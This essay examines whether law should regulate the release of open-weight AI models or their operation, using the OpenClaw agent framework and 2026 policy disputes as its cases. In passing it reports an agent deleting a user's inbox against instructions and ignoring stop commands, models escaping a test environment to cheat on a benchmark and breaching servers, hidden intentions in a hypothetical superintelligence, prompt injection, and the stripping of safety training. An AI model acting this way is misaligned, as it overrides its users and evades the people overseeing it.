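# Regulating the release of open-source AI code and models, and regulating AI agents in operation

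## From published code to a running agent

An AI agent is a running computer system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by calling tools and taking actions, such as answering email or editing files. Anyone with a reasonably good computer can assemble one from free parts that other people have published online. A lawmaker worried about the harm agents do can therefore regulate two acts, release and operation. Release, or publication, means making code or a model available for others to copy, whether free or paid. Operation means running a system that takes inputs and produces effects, for example on a network. Many writers call operation "deployment", though some statutes use "deploy" for release as well. The distinction matters to people such as Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, who argues that law should regulate use and leave release alone.

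Several layers are involved in going from published code to a running agent: the model's weights, the code that runs them, the agent framework, the configuration, the running instance and, often, a hosted service that supplies some of the other layers. Different people control these layers, and only some can be withdrawn after release. OpenClaw, an agent framework that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025, involves all of them and is a convenient example.

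### The model and the code that runs it

Model weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how an AI model behaves. On a disk, they are a large file that does nothing. The developer (whoever trains a model, or writes and publishes code) fully controls that file as long as nobody else has a copy. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and lets customers send requests through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Other companies, including Alibaba with its Qwen models, put weights online. A model is open-weight if other people can download and run its weights, even if the developer keeps other things private.

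A developer who regrets openly releasing a model can take down the download page but cannot delete the copies others have already downloaded. Recipients can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost, and publish the altered version.

Open-weight is a weaker term than open-source. Anyone who has the source code of an ordinary program, the text its programmers wrote, can see how the program works and rebuild it. A model's weights don't show how it works in the same way. A developer can also publish the weights but withhold the training data and training code, so that outsiders can run and fine-tune the model but cannot retrace how it was made. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, adopted a definition for AI that requires the weights, the code, and enough information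 about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Licence terms can also make a model less than fully open source. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require any company with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. Even so, people in the field often call any downloadable model open source.

A model's weights need a program to load them and compute answers. *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind the best-known site for sharing models, shows how to do this with two commands. The first installs llama.cpp, a free program for running models on modest hardware. The second downloads a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen model and starts it, which takes no more than 32 gigabytes of memory. The compressed copy comes from a third party, Unsloth, so the command would still work if Alibaba withdrew its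 own files. llama.cpp runs a model the same way whether it is used for translating recipes or for an agent. Its developers decide what goes into the next version but can't control the versions people have already installed.

### The framework, and how OpenClaw grew

A model on its own only turns text into more text. An agent framework is the code that makes an agent possible by connecting the model to tools, memory and permissions. The framework sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. If the reply names a tool, the framework runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, repeating this until a reply names no tool. In OpenClaw, a program called the Gateway connects the parts. According to *The trust boundary*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the Gateway holds the connections to chat apps, the settings and the credentials. The user writes to the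 agent from WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack.

Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project named "WhatsApp Relay". The first commit, or saved change to the code, dates from 25 November 2025 (Willison, 2026). He then called it Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, until Anthropic raised trademark concerns (Scientific American, *OpenClaw*). It became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 (wiki entry *OpenClaw*) and OpenClaw a few days later. By then it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, where a star is a kind of public bookmark. Willison counted 196,000 stars and 600 contributors by mid-February. On 26 August it had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks (GitHub, *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*).

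Those numbers measure attention to a publication and are a poor guide to how many agents are running. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, observed that public interest peaked in March 2026 and has since fallen considerably. The project's own accounts of its use differ. A July post reported 4.5 million new "claws" a week, without saying how many stay switched on. In September Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, wrote on the project's blog that actual deployment of persistent agents "remains limited" and that most organisations' IT departments ban such platforms by default. Lin was introducing a product meant to solve that problem, and the July post was introducing the project's new foundation to the public, so neither account is neutral, and nobody has published a neutral count.

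In February Steinberger announced on his site, steipete.me, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the company's continued support the same day. The foundation opened in July as an American non-profit with paid staff. In the OpenClaw announcement, its founders named OpenAI as a major donor and said that "Peter keeps making the calls", especially the technical ones. Steinberger, an OpenAI employee, therefore makes the final decisions on a project that its stewards call independent.

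The licence gives users a firmer guarantee. An open-source licence lets people use, change and share code, and the author cannot normally withdraw that permission. Under OpenClaw's MIT licence, anyone may copy, modify and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. The authors disclaim all warranty and liability. If the foundation took the project in a direction people disliked, they could fork it, which means making a separate copy that they can change and maintain without permission. Many of the 81,000 forks on GitHub are probably idle copies, but some are projects in their own right. ClawMongo, for instance, keeps OpenClaw's tools and chat channels but moves its memory into a different database.

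The renaming of January 2026 was a small test of whether published code can be recalled. Steinberger complied with Anthropic's legal complaint, but a copy of the code is still on GitHub under the name Clawdbot, with the old name throughout its front page. A safety fix likewise reaches people who update but misses forks whose owners don't bother. Steinberger told GitHub's interviewers that companies seldom contribute back and tend to keep a fork, "not caring".

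The only real control the maintainers keep is over the default settings. They told the same interviewers that users complained about tighter limits on where the agent could work, while looser limits risked security incidents.

### What the operator adds

Downloading OpenClaw puts files on a disk and does not yet affect anyone else. The user must next attach a model. OpenClaw's *Ollama*, a page on a popular program for running models, lists the options as a model in the cloud, a model on the user's own hardware, or a mixture. With a closed model such as Claude, the vendor receives the text of every task, including any email the agent has read, and can refuse to answer. With an open-weight model on the user's own machine, no outside company can see or refuse the requests. Self-hosting means running a model or agent on machines one controls, with no vendor in between. Many OpenClaw users self-host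 only the framework and use a model in someone else's data centre.

So far the system can only talk. Once the user connects an email account, it can read messages from strangers and send email in the user's name. With access to a shell, the computer's command line, it can start programs, move or delete files, install software, and do nearly anything else its owner's account can do. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that the assistant can "execute arbitrary shell commands", read and write files, and message anyone it has a channel to.

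An agent's operator is the company or individual that runs it and sets its permissions. For security purposes, OpenClaw's maintainers use a broader definition and treat anyone who can edit the settings file as a trusted operator. They also warn that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority its owner has delegated to it. For example, a relative in a group chat may be instructing an agent that can access the owner's files.

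OpenClaw's default settings are permissive. Its sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which commands run without touching the rest of the computer, is off unless the operator turns it on. In its standard form, the sandbox has no network connection and cannot change the system's files. By default, the agent also runs commands on the main machine without asking for approval, which the maintainers defend as intentional for an assistant that serves one trusted person. Operators can tighten these settings, but James Wilson, a technology editor whom Krebs on Security (2026) interviewed, thinks many do not and simply start the program on their laptop. In those cases the publisher has in effect chosen the permissions, although the operator formally grants them.

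Permissions are easy to withdraw. The operator can disconnect the mailbox or switch off the shell, and the email provider can cancel the agent's credential, but the foundation cannot do any of these.

### The running instance

A running instance is a live process that combines the framework, model and settings. OpenClaw stays on in the background and wakes on a timer that its users call the heartbeat. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026) describes the agents checking their objectives and acting, often while the owner sleeps. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a question, an OpenClaw instance may send a message at four in the morning because of an instruction it received the week before.

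Whoever can reach the machine controls the agent instance running on it. Krebs on Security reports that in late February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox in bulk anyway. Messages from her phone ordering it to stop had no effect, and she had to run to the computer. An operator can therefore stop an instance by killing its process, but may not be able to undo what it has already done. Li calls the deletion irreversible in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. Stopping one instance also doesn't stop any others. OpenClaw has had a series of worse security failures, which raise the separate problem of finding the people who run such machines.

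### The hosted service

Some operators rent part of the chain as a hosted service, meaning one or more layers that a company runs on its own machines for customers. The service may supply only the model, as Anthropic does through its API, or the whole agent. OpenClaw's maintainers, for example, advise anyone hosting agents for several organisations to give each organisation its own isolated Gateway. Unlike at the other layers, a single company can withdraw a hosted model or agent from all its customers on the same day.

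Anthropic did roughly that in the spring of 2026. Many OpenClaw users had been running their agents on ordinary Claude subscriptions at a flat monthly price. On 4 April Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans through outside frameworks, and The Next Web (2026) reported that some faced costs up to 50 times higher. They could still pay by use or through the API, according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*. In June Anthropic softened the change with a separate monthly credit for outside agents, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan, as the software company Zed told its customers. The dispute was about price, not safety, but it shows that a host with accounts, payment details and a view of the traffic can single out one kind of use and change the terms for everyone engaged in it.

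It also shows the limits of that power. Hugging Face had published its guide for stranded users a week before the cut-off. They could switch to GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on other firms' servers, or use llama.cpp to run a model on their own computers without a host. Either way, they only had to change a few lines of settings, and the framework, the mailbox and the shell access stayed the same. However, a model that fits on a home computer is generally weaker than the best hosted ones. In the OpenClaw blog post introducing the new name, Steinberger urged people to use strong models because of prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an agent will read. A user who leaves a host may therefore end up with an agent that strangers can more easily hijack, and with no company able to notice.

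### Where a duty could attach

Under existing law, the first answer to who pays is the AI agent's owner or user. Li, an actuary, takes it as settled that AI agents are tools and that courts attribute their actions to their owners. The Bloomberg Government article reaches a similar conclusion from the old law of agency, in which a principal delegates a goal, the agent chooses the means, and the consequences bind the principal. An OpenClaw user delegates as this law requires, but the software is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it.

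Both arguments focus on the operator and on the period after something has gone wrong. A legislature that wants to prevent harm could place legal duties on more people. By the time an agent empties a mailbox, a developer has trained a model and perhaps published it, maintainers have decided which safeguards are on by default, an operator has given the agent a password and shell access, and a host may have supplied the computing power. The legislature has to decide at which of these steps a legal duty should apply.

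## The case for leaving publication free and regulating use

Jeremy Howard argued in June 2024 that the law should place duties on whoever runs an AI system rather than on whoever publishes its parts. He was opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of very large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, wanted developers to confirm that a large model was safe before releasing it and also wanted open-source AI to keep thriving, but Howard thought a law on release could not achieve both.

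### Howard's argument on SB 1047

Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, noticed that the bill used the words "release" and "deploy" without defining either. He proposed to separate release from operation, which he called deployment. A company can deploy a model purely internally, and he saw no safety reason to treat that case differently. The argument goes as follows:

1. Weights are a list of numbers, and the code that runs them multiplies and adds such lists. Neither affects anything until someone connects the model to inputs and lets its outputs influence something.
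2. Harm can therefore arise only once someone deploys a system.
3. Large firms such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly deploy their models and keep the weights, while open-source projects release theirs.
4. A law on release therefore burdens open-source projects and spares the large firms. A law on deployment applies to anyone who runs a system.
5. So the law should cover deployment and leave release alone.

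To show how inert a model is, Howard printed the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B, all tiny decimals, and pointed out that the code for running it takes fewer than 300 lines. He argued that using weights to do harm requires a further act, and that the law should address that act.

He also argued that nobody can guarantee at release that a model is safe, because anyone who downloads it can change how it behaves. His example was Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B, whose answer to a question about Taiwan was that the island had never been a country. Other developers fine-tuned it in about 0.03% of the original training time to produce Dolphin, which described Taiwan as a sovereign state with a disputed status. Wiener had proposed to free the original developer from liability only if someone else's fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original computation, so Alibaba would have remained liable for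 Dolphin. A developer cannot show before release that a model is incapable of harm if a stranger can remake it in a few hours. In Howard's view, requiring developers to do so would amount to a ban on releasing large models.

A running system is easier to judge than a model alone because it has particular inputs, outputs and users. Its operator can test it, add human oversight and a way to appeal, and filter what goes in and comes out. Existing laws, such as those against theft and racial profiling, already cover much of the harm an operator might do with it. Howard therefore proposed keeping most of SB 1047 and changing "model" to "system" throughout.

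An incident two years later supports Howard's choice to regulate deployment, and especially to include internal use. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face's servers while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Howard's rule would have applied because OpenAI was running the models, but a law confined to release would not have, since OpenAI was not publishing them.

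In *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047*, published two days after his first article, Howard (2024) traced the bill's definition of an AI model to another bill, AB 2885. Staff of a Californian legislative committee had told him that the drafters took the definition from there, and that every definition AB 2885 drew on described a system. Howard had already argued that the wording, read literally, missed base models, which only predict missing words and do not themselves influence any environment. The staff's account gave him evidence that his proposed correction matched the definition's original purpose.

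In his first article, Howard had written that regulating deployment alone would not reduce safety. In the second, he conceded that such a law would not stop a bad actor from using a released model to cause harm on purpose, and would only keep well-meaning people from causing it by accident. He wrote that legislators had to choose between central control, where only employees of big companies have direct access, and wide access, which strengthens good and bad users alike. He called this a question of values, so on his account the technical facts about weights do not settle it.

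Wiener amended the bill in August 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the final version made developers liable for, and required them to be able to shut down, only the models they "directly control". This partly addressed the complaint that developers cannot shut down copies run by other people. The European Audiovisual Observatory records that the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

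Newsom's reasons only partly overlap with Howard's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He also warned that smaller models outside the bill might be just as dangerous, and insisted that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His message therefore supports considering how AI is used, but it does not mention open source or endorse free release.

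### Permission, forks and volunteers

Howard based his argument on what a model is. A separate argument, based on how open-source projects work, applies to agent frameworks such as OpenClaw as much as to models.

An open-source author gives permission in advance to strangers. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* does not allow a licence to exclude any person or group, or to forbid use in any field. A licence may warn users about export restrictions but may not include them in its terms. A law requiring publishers to release their work only to approved users would therefore end open-source publication as the movement defines it. Legislators could regulate the users themselves without this effect, because an open-source licence excuses nobody from obeying the law.

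For AI models the permission is often less complete. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, found that licences allowing any use were losing ground to licences with acceptable-use policies, which prohibit certain purposes. Some publishers evidently want a say in what happens after release. However, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on the same site and found that licences tend to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones (copyleft lets people change a work if they share the result on the same terms). The licence of a derived model may therefore omit a prohibition in the original model's licence.

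No one supervises the copies of published code and models. OpenClaw's maintainers cannot inspect its forks, and developers of open models cannot inspect the even larger number of models derived from theirs. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 models derived from Qwen and 140,000 derived from Llama, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary. A company that keeps its model private can comply with a duty to prevent misuse because it can monitor customers and suspend their accounts. An equally careful company that publishes its model cannot comply, because it does not control the copies.

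Many maintainers are also unpaid. In *I am not a supplier*, Depierre (2022) objected to companies and policymakers who treat volunteers as part of a "software supply chain". Volunteers publish code under licences that disclaim all liability, and they have no business relationship with the companies that use it. Depierre offered to follow a company's rules once the company pays a fair price under a different licence, in a statement reprinted by the newsletter Ministry of Intrigue. As an example of what maintainers put up with, David A. Wheeler of the Linux Foundation cites an email to Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl. The sender, who was not Stenberg's customer, demanded a formal, detailed response about a security flaw in a different program, Log4j.

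This is a good reason to spare volunteers from paperwork, but not the companies that train the largest open-weight models. A threshold based on training cost, like the one in SB 1047, would exempt nearly all volunteers. Defenders of free publication reply that the costs of a law extend beyond the companies it covers. Techdirt (2026) argues that mandatory safety testing can become expensive box-checking that only the largest firms can afford, which protects them from smaller rivals. AI Frontiers adds that when open models improve enough to cross a threshold, their developers suddenly face uncertain liability and have no clear way to comply.

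Supporters also argue that open release lets outsiders inspect models. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, cite the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and argue that more engineers can correct unwanted behaviour when a model is open. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that if the United States restricted Chinese models, they would remain available elsewhere, but American security researchers and government evaluators would find it harder to examine them.

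The analogy with ordinary software is weaker than these writers suggest, because weights are much less readable than source code. Outsiders can run the model, probe it and retrain it, but they cannot correct the copies that other people already have. Direct access still helps defenders. Axios reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the July 2026 attack, closed commercial models blocked its requests on security grounds, and the company used open models on its own machines instead.

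### Who holds the view in 2026, and what they ask for

The question became urgent after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones, on July 16, 2026. Officials in Washington began discussing restrictions on Chinese open models. They also accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

On 24 July Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, published an open letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It launched with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, but not OpenAI or Google. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had quoted an OpenAI spokesperson who supported open source within a national framework, which the company had not spelled out. TechRadar's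 *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) reported that OpenAI signed soon after the launch and that Google still had not. Google signed over the same weekend. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, and the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes OpenClaw. Anthropic did not sign, although it says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

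The signatories make four requests of policymakers:

- give startups and researchers more access to computing power;
- invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods;
- avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas";
- deal with the unlawful copying of closed models through targeted legal and commercial measures, without sweeping limits on distillation.

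They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights once they release them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

The signatories' position is narrower than Howard's. They oppose prohibition and early restriction, but they do not say that release should stay exempt from law forever, and they propose no duties for operators. A company that expects to accept some release rules later could sign without contradicting itself, which may explain how OpenAI could join so soon after calling for a national framework.

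Commercial interest explains some of the support. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that free models create customers for Nvidia's chips and that Replit, another signatory, builds its products on other companies' models. OpenAI, which mainly sells access to closed models, has less obvious reasons. Forlini suggests that it fears government control over which models companies may offer, since it had to work closely with officials before launching a model in June. These motives are a reason to check the signatories' factual claims, but they do not make the argument wrong.

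Individual writers and groups ask for different things. Lambert and Xu, whose essay came out five weeks before the letter, feared that Washington would regulate or ban open source, perhaps without meaning to. They accept that the security implications of the most capable open models deserve monitoring, and they want public support for American open models instead of limits on Chinese ones. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asks in *Model Panic* for investment in ways to validate models, voluntary federal guidelines and more research. The Open Source Initiative wants governments to evaluate and label open models and to fund open-source maintainers.

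*Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) comes closest to Howard's reasoning. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, imagines two developers who start with the same open model. One builds a scam-call operation and the other a nurse-advice line, and the difference lies in the framework around the model. He proposes no statute, but urges developers to use open frameworks and keep a second model ready.

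Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, would focus policy on the point where a model's outputs become actions. Stout argues that companies selling access to models may be the "least-cost avoiders", an economist's term for whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, because they see account creation, payments and patterns of use. Regulation would then apply to hosted services but not to published files.

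Other supporters of openness want more open models but accept that developers should have some duties at release. The AI Frontiers contributor would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. If necessary, developers of the most advanced models would have to obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose giving leading labs legal protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the labs would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation.

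So far American policy has stayed close to what the signatories wanted. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for evaluating advanced models. According to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of releases. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the resulting programme apparently excludes open-weight models altogether, and attributes this partly to the industry campaign. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a ban but thinks the exemption makes no sense. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version. He sees no reason why publishing the weights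 should exempt that version from review.

### Whether rules on use are enough

Howard's premises establish that harm occurs when a model is operated, but not that operation is the only stage at which anyone can prevent it. Poison in a sealed bottle harms nobody, yet the law regulates who may sell it and what cap the bottle must have. Release is also the last moment at which one known party holds every copy of a model. After that, regulators have to find each operator to enforce a rule on use, and Howard concedes that such a rule would not stop those who intend harm. He needs a further premise to reach his conclusion, either that rules on release would prevent little harm or that their drawbacks would be too great.

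His claim that nobody can guarantee a bare model's safety provides such a premise only against a law that requires a guarantee. A legislature could instead require a developer to measure what the model can do, including after its safety training has been removed, and to publish or act on the results. The evaluations proposed by AI Frontiers and the Manhattan Institute show that some supporters of open models consider testing before release workable. Techdirt's objection to the expense would still apply, but it doesn't show that testing is impossible.

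Krikorian and the R Street Institute argue that restricting release would prevent little. Krikorian observes that a company's power to revoke access comes from its contract with customers, and that the attackers people worry about were never customers. Many of the strongest open models come from developers outside the US government's reach, and two million open models are already on Hugging Face. R Street points to Claude Mythos, a model skilled at finding security flaws, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered to only a few organisations. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle obtained comparable results on the same software by using several older open-weight models together.

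That case is good evidence that restricting one model does not stop people from getting an ability that other models also provide. It is weaker evidence against controls on release, because the firms used models that developers had already published. MacCarthy also disputes that a ban would be useless, since most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law can reach those companies. He admits that regulating foreign providers would require international cooperation.

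Defenders can also point to safeguards that can stop a model's output from causing harm. AI Frontiers lists banks that block transactions, social media platforms that moderate content, security companies that close vulnerabilities, and suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons. These work whether the attacker's model is open or closed. Stout's preferred safeguard, monitoring by the company that sells access, does not cover someone who runs a model at home.

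Controlling release also carries risks. Howard fears that limits on release would concentrate a very great source of power in a few companies, and AI Frontiers' contributor describes a "digital feudalism" in which everyone else rents essential tools from those companies. Someone who gives this danger enough weight can admit that free release will allow some harm and still prefer it. The argument for regulating use then rests on a comparison of the two dangers and depends little on the inertness of weights.

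The most careful defence of the signatories' preference for acting on demonstrated harm comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who calls himself neutral on open weights and doubts that they can last. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that advocates should press for restrictions in advance only where waiting for the first serious incident would be too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not of criminal hacking, because governments would react long before the damage became overwhelming. He also expects governments to react in time to biological attacks, because AI would make them twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, and a small attack would provoke a ban. He acknowledges that a small attack may not come in time, because such attacks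 are very rare and AI is progressing fast.

Waiting also has a cost that a ban after the first attack could not undo, since nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

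## The case for regulating the release of capable models

People who want the law to cover release argue first that nobody can recall the copies of a model once it is released. They can accept Howard's point that weights on a disk harm no one, but they argue that for a small number of very dangerous abilities, a rule that applies only once someone is running the model applies too late.

### Release as the last point of control

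A company can publish a private model later, but it cannot make a published model private again. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call releases "one-directional" for this reason. They work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and at Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5. GPT-4Chan, a model trained to imitate the hate speech of an internet forum, was an early example. Hugging Face eventually removed it, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and copies remained available elsewhere, according to Harris's *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (2023). Harris, a former Meta employee, calls the decision to launch such a system "an irreversible imposition of risk upon society".

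After publication, the developer can also no longer monitor users, close their accounts, limit how much each of them generates, or fix a flaw for everyone at once. Tse and colleagues add that many products may depend on a few open models, so an unrepaired flaw in one model can cause failures in all the products that depend on it at the same time.

A model's own safeguards are not enough to prevent misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but others can undo that training. Once a skilled team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, users without those skills can download it. MacCarthy cites Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who told a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, though MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked. Users can also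 weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless material.

Finally, some operators will ignore any law. Harris observes that criminal syndicates and hostile intelligence agencies disregard licence terms. He thinks there are hundreds or even thousands of such groups, and that most could not train a comparable model themselves. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's licence, which prohibited military use but allegedly did not stop people from using the models for Chinese military purposes. If a single misuse could be catastrophic, and the people most likely to attempt it won't obey rules on use, regulation has to apply before release.

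"Last point of control" is a slight exaggeration. Release ends control over who has the model, but Harris would also put duties on social networks and on suppliers of synthetic genetic material, and these would still work after release. The argument also requires that attackers could not easily get the same ability elsewhere. Tse and colleagues accept that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible, so deciding which releases the argument covers requires measuring what each one adds.

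The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, replies that developers release open models after testing them, and after similarly capable models have been available through an API for some time. He thinks the real risk is a leak from a leading lab, because a model is only a few terabytes of data and one person with access could take it. The risk of a leak is a good reason to make closed labs guard their weights, but it does not weaken the case for release rules, because a leak and a release are dangerous for the same reason. The sequence he describes for open releases will also last only as long as open developers stay behind closed labs and keep testing voluntarily.

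### What supporters would require

Supporters of release rules do not want to cover every model, so they need a threshold. Harris proposed several in 2023, any one of which would classify a model as higher-risk:

- training that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences;
- a training cost above $100,000;
- more than 10 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights);
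- better results than current models on tests of ability or risk;
- the ability to produce highly realistic images, audio and video.

Meeting one criterion would have been enough for the rules to apply, so the cost limit alone could have made start-ups and university laboratories subject to them. Later proposals rely more on what a model can do, which is more directly related to the danger but harder to measure.

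Harris also wanted the strictest procedure. He called for a pause on all new open releases until developers could show that removing a model's safety features would cost about as much as training a similar model. Developers would have to register every system above the threshold, including existing ones, and regulators could block a release or revoke a developer's licence. Harris had set out to write rules for open models, but he applied nearly all of them to closed models too because he found they made sense for both, although closed developers would find it much easier to comply.

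Mandatory testing is a milder requirement, with or without a ban on models that fail. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes the tests, and MacCarthy proposes both. Özcan and colleagues, like Tse and colleagues, favour staged or gated release, in which developers widen access gradually or give it only to approved people.

Proposals for outright bans have come mainly from American officials concerned about China. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered trade restrictions on several Chinese labs in 2025, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July 2026. The irreversibility argument does little to support such measures, because they would depend on who made a model, and a dangerous American model is just as hard to recall as a Chinese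 one.

### Anthropic's position and the charge that it amounts to a ban

Amodei set out his position in a statement on Anthropic's website a few days after the industry letter of July 2026. He denied that the company wanted a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. He argues that open weights are irrelevant to this threat, because the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret.

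His secondary fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may carry more risk here, for the reasons already given. But he sees no use in banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

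Besides tighter controls on chips and distillation, Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomes industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He thinks testing should settle such questions. He admits that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks China might agree because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

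The statement does not specify who would run the tests, how capable a model must be to need one, or what would happen to a model that failed. Critics assume the result would amount to a ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, charges that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good" and notes that it has never released an open-weight model. He expects open models to become basic infrastructure, as Linux did for the internet, and warns that American restrictions would ensure that developers build on foreign models. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, argues more bluntly that advocating "what amounts to a ban" is advocating a ban. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, sees a commercial motive and accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with (Fortune, 2026).

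A test that applied equally to everyone could still work as a ban on the best open models. Suppose two companies train identical models with some hazardous knowledge of biology. The company that sells access can pass by showing that it filters requests and checks its customers. The company that wants to publish its weights cannot rely on filters, because others will remove them, so an honest examiner must test its model without them, and the model may fail. Tse and colleagues accept this result and argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

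Masnick is right that a uniform test would burden some developers more than others. Whether this is unfair depends on why a model fails. If strangers could use the downloaded model to make a pathogen, the test is meant to keep it off the internet. If the developer fails because it cannot afford the process, or because examiners demand proof that no misuse is possible, the test amounts to a ban, which Amodei says he is not proposing. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls the position defensible in principle but says it suits a well-capitalised company.

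Open developers may also be able to pass by removing hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which such models resisted later tampering far better than models that developers had patched after training, with no loss on unrelated tasks. Sanfilippo thinks a model could omit some branches of science and remain useful. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies to it. Researchers at Anthropic and AE Studio have tried confining selected abilities to modules that a developer could withhold at release, but so far only on a small scale.

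The Next Web finds a tension between Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's complaint in June 2026, after an American export-control order led the company to switch off two models worldwide. Anthropic argued that the capability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A test that applied to every capable model would avoid singling out one company, but only if it also covered foreign developers, which is why so much of Amodei's proposal depends on Chinese cooperation.

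### Tiers and stages

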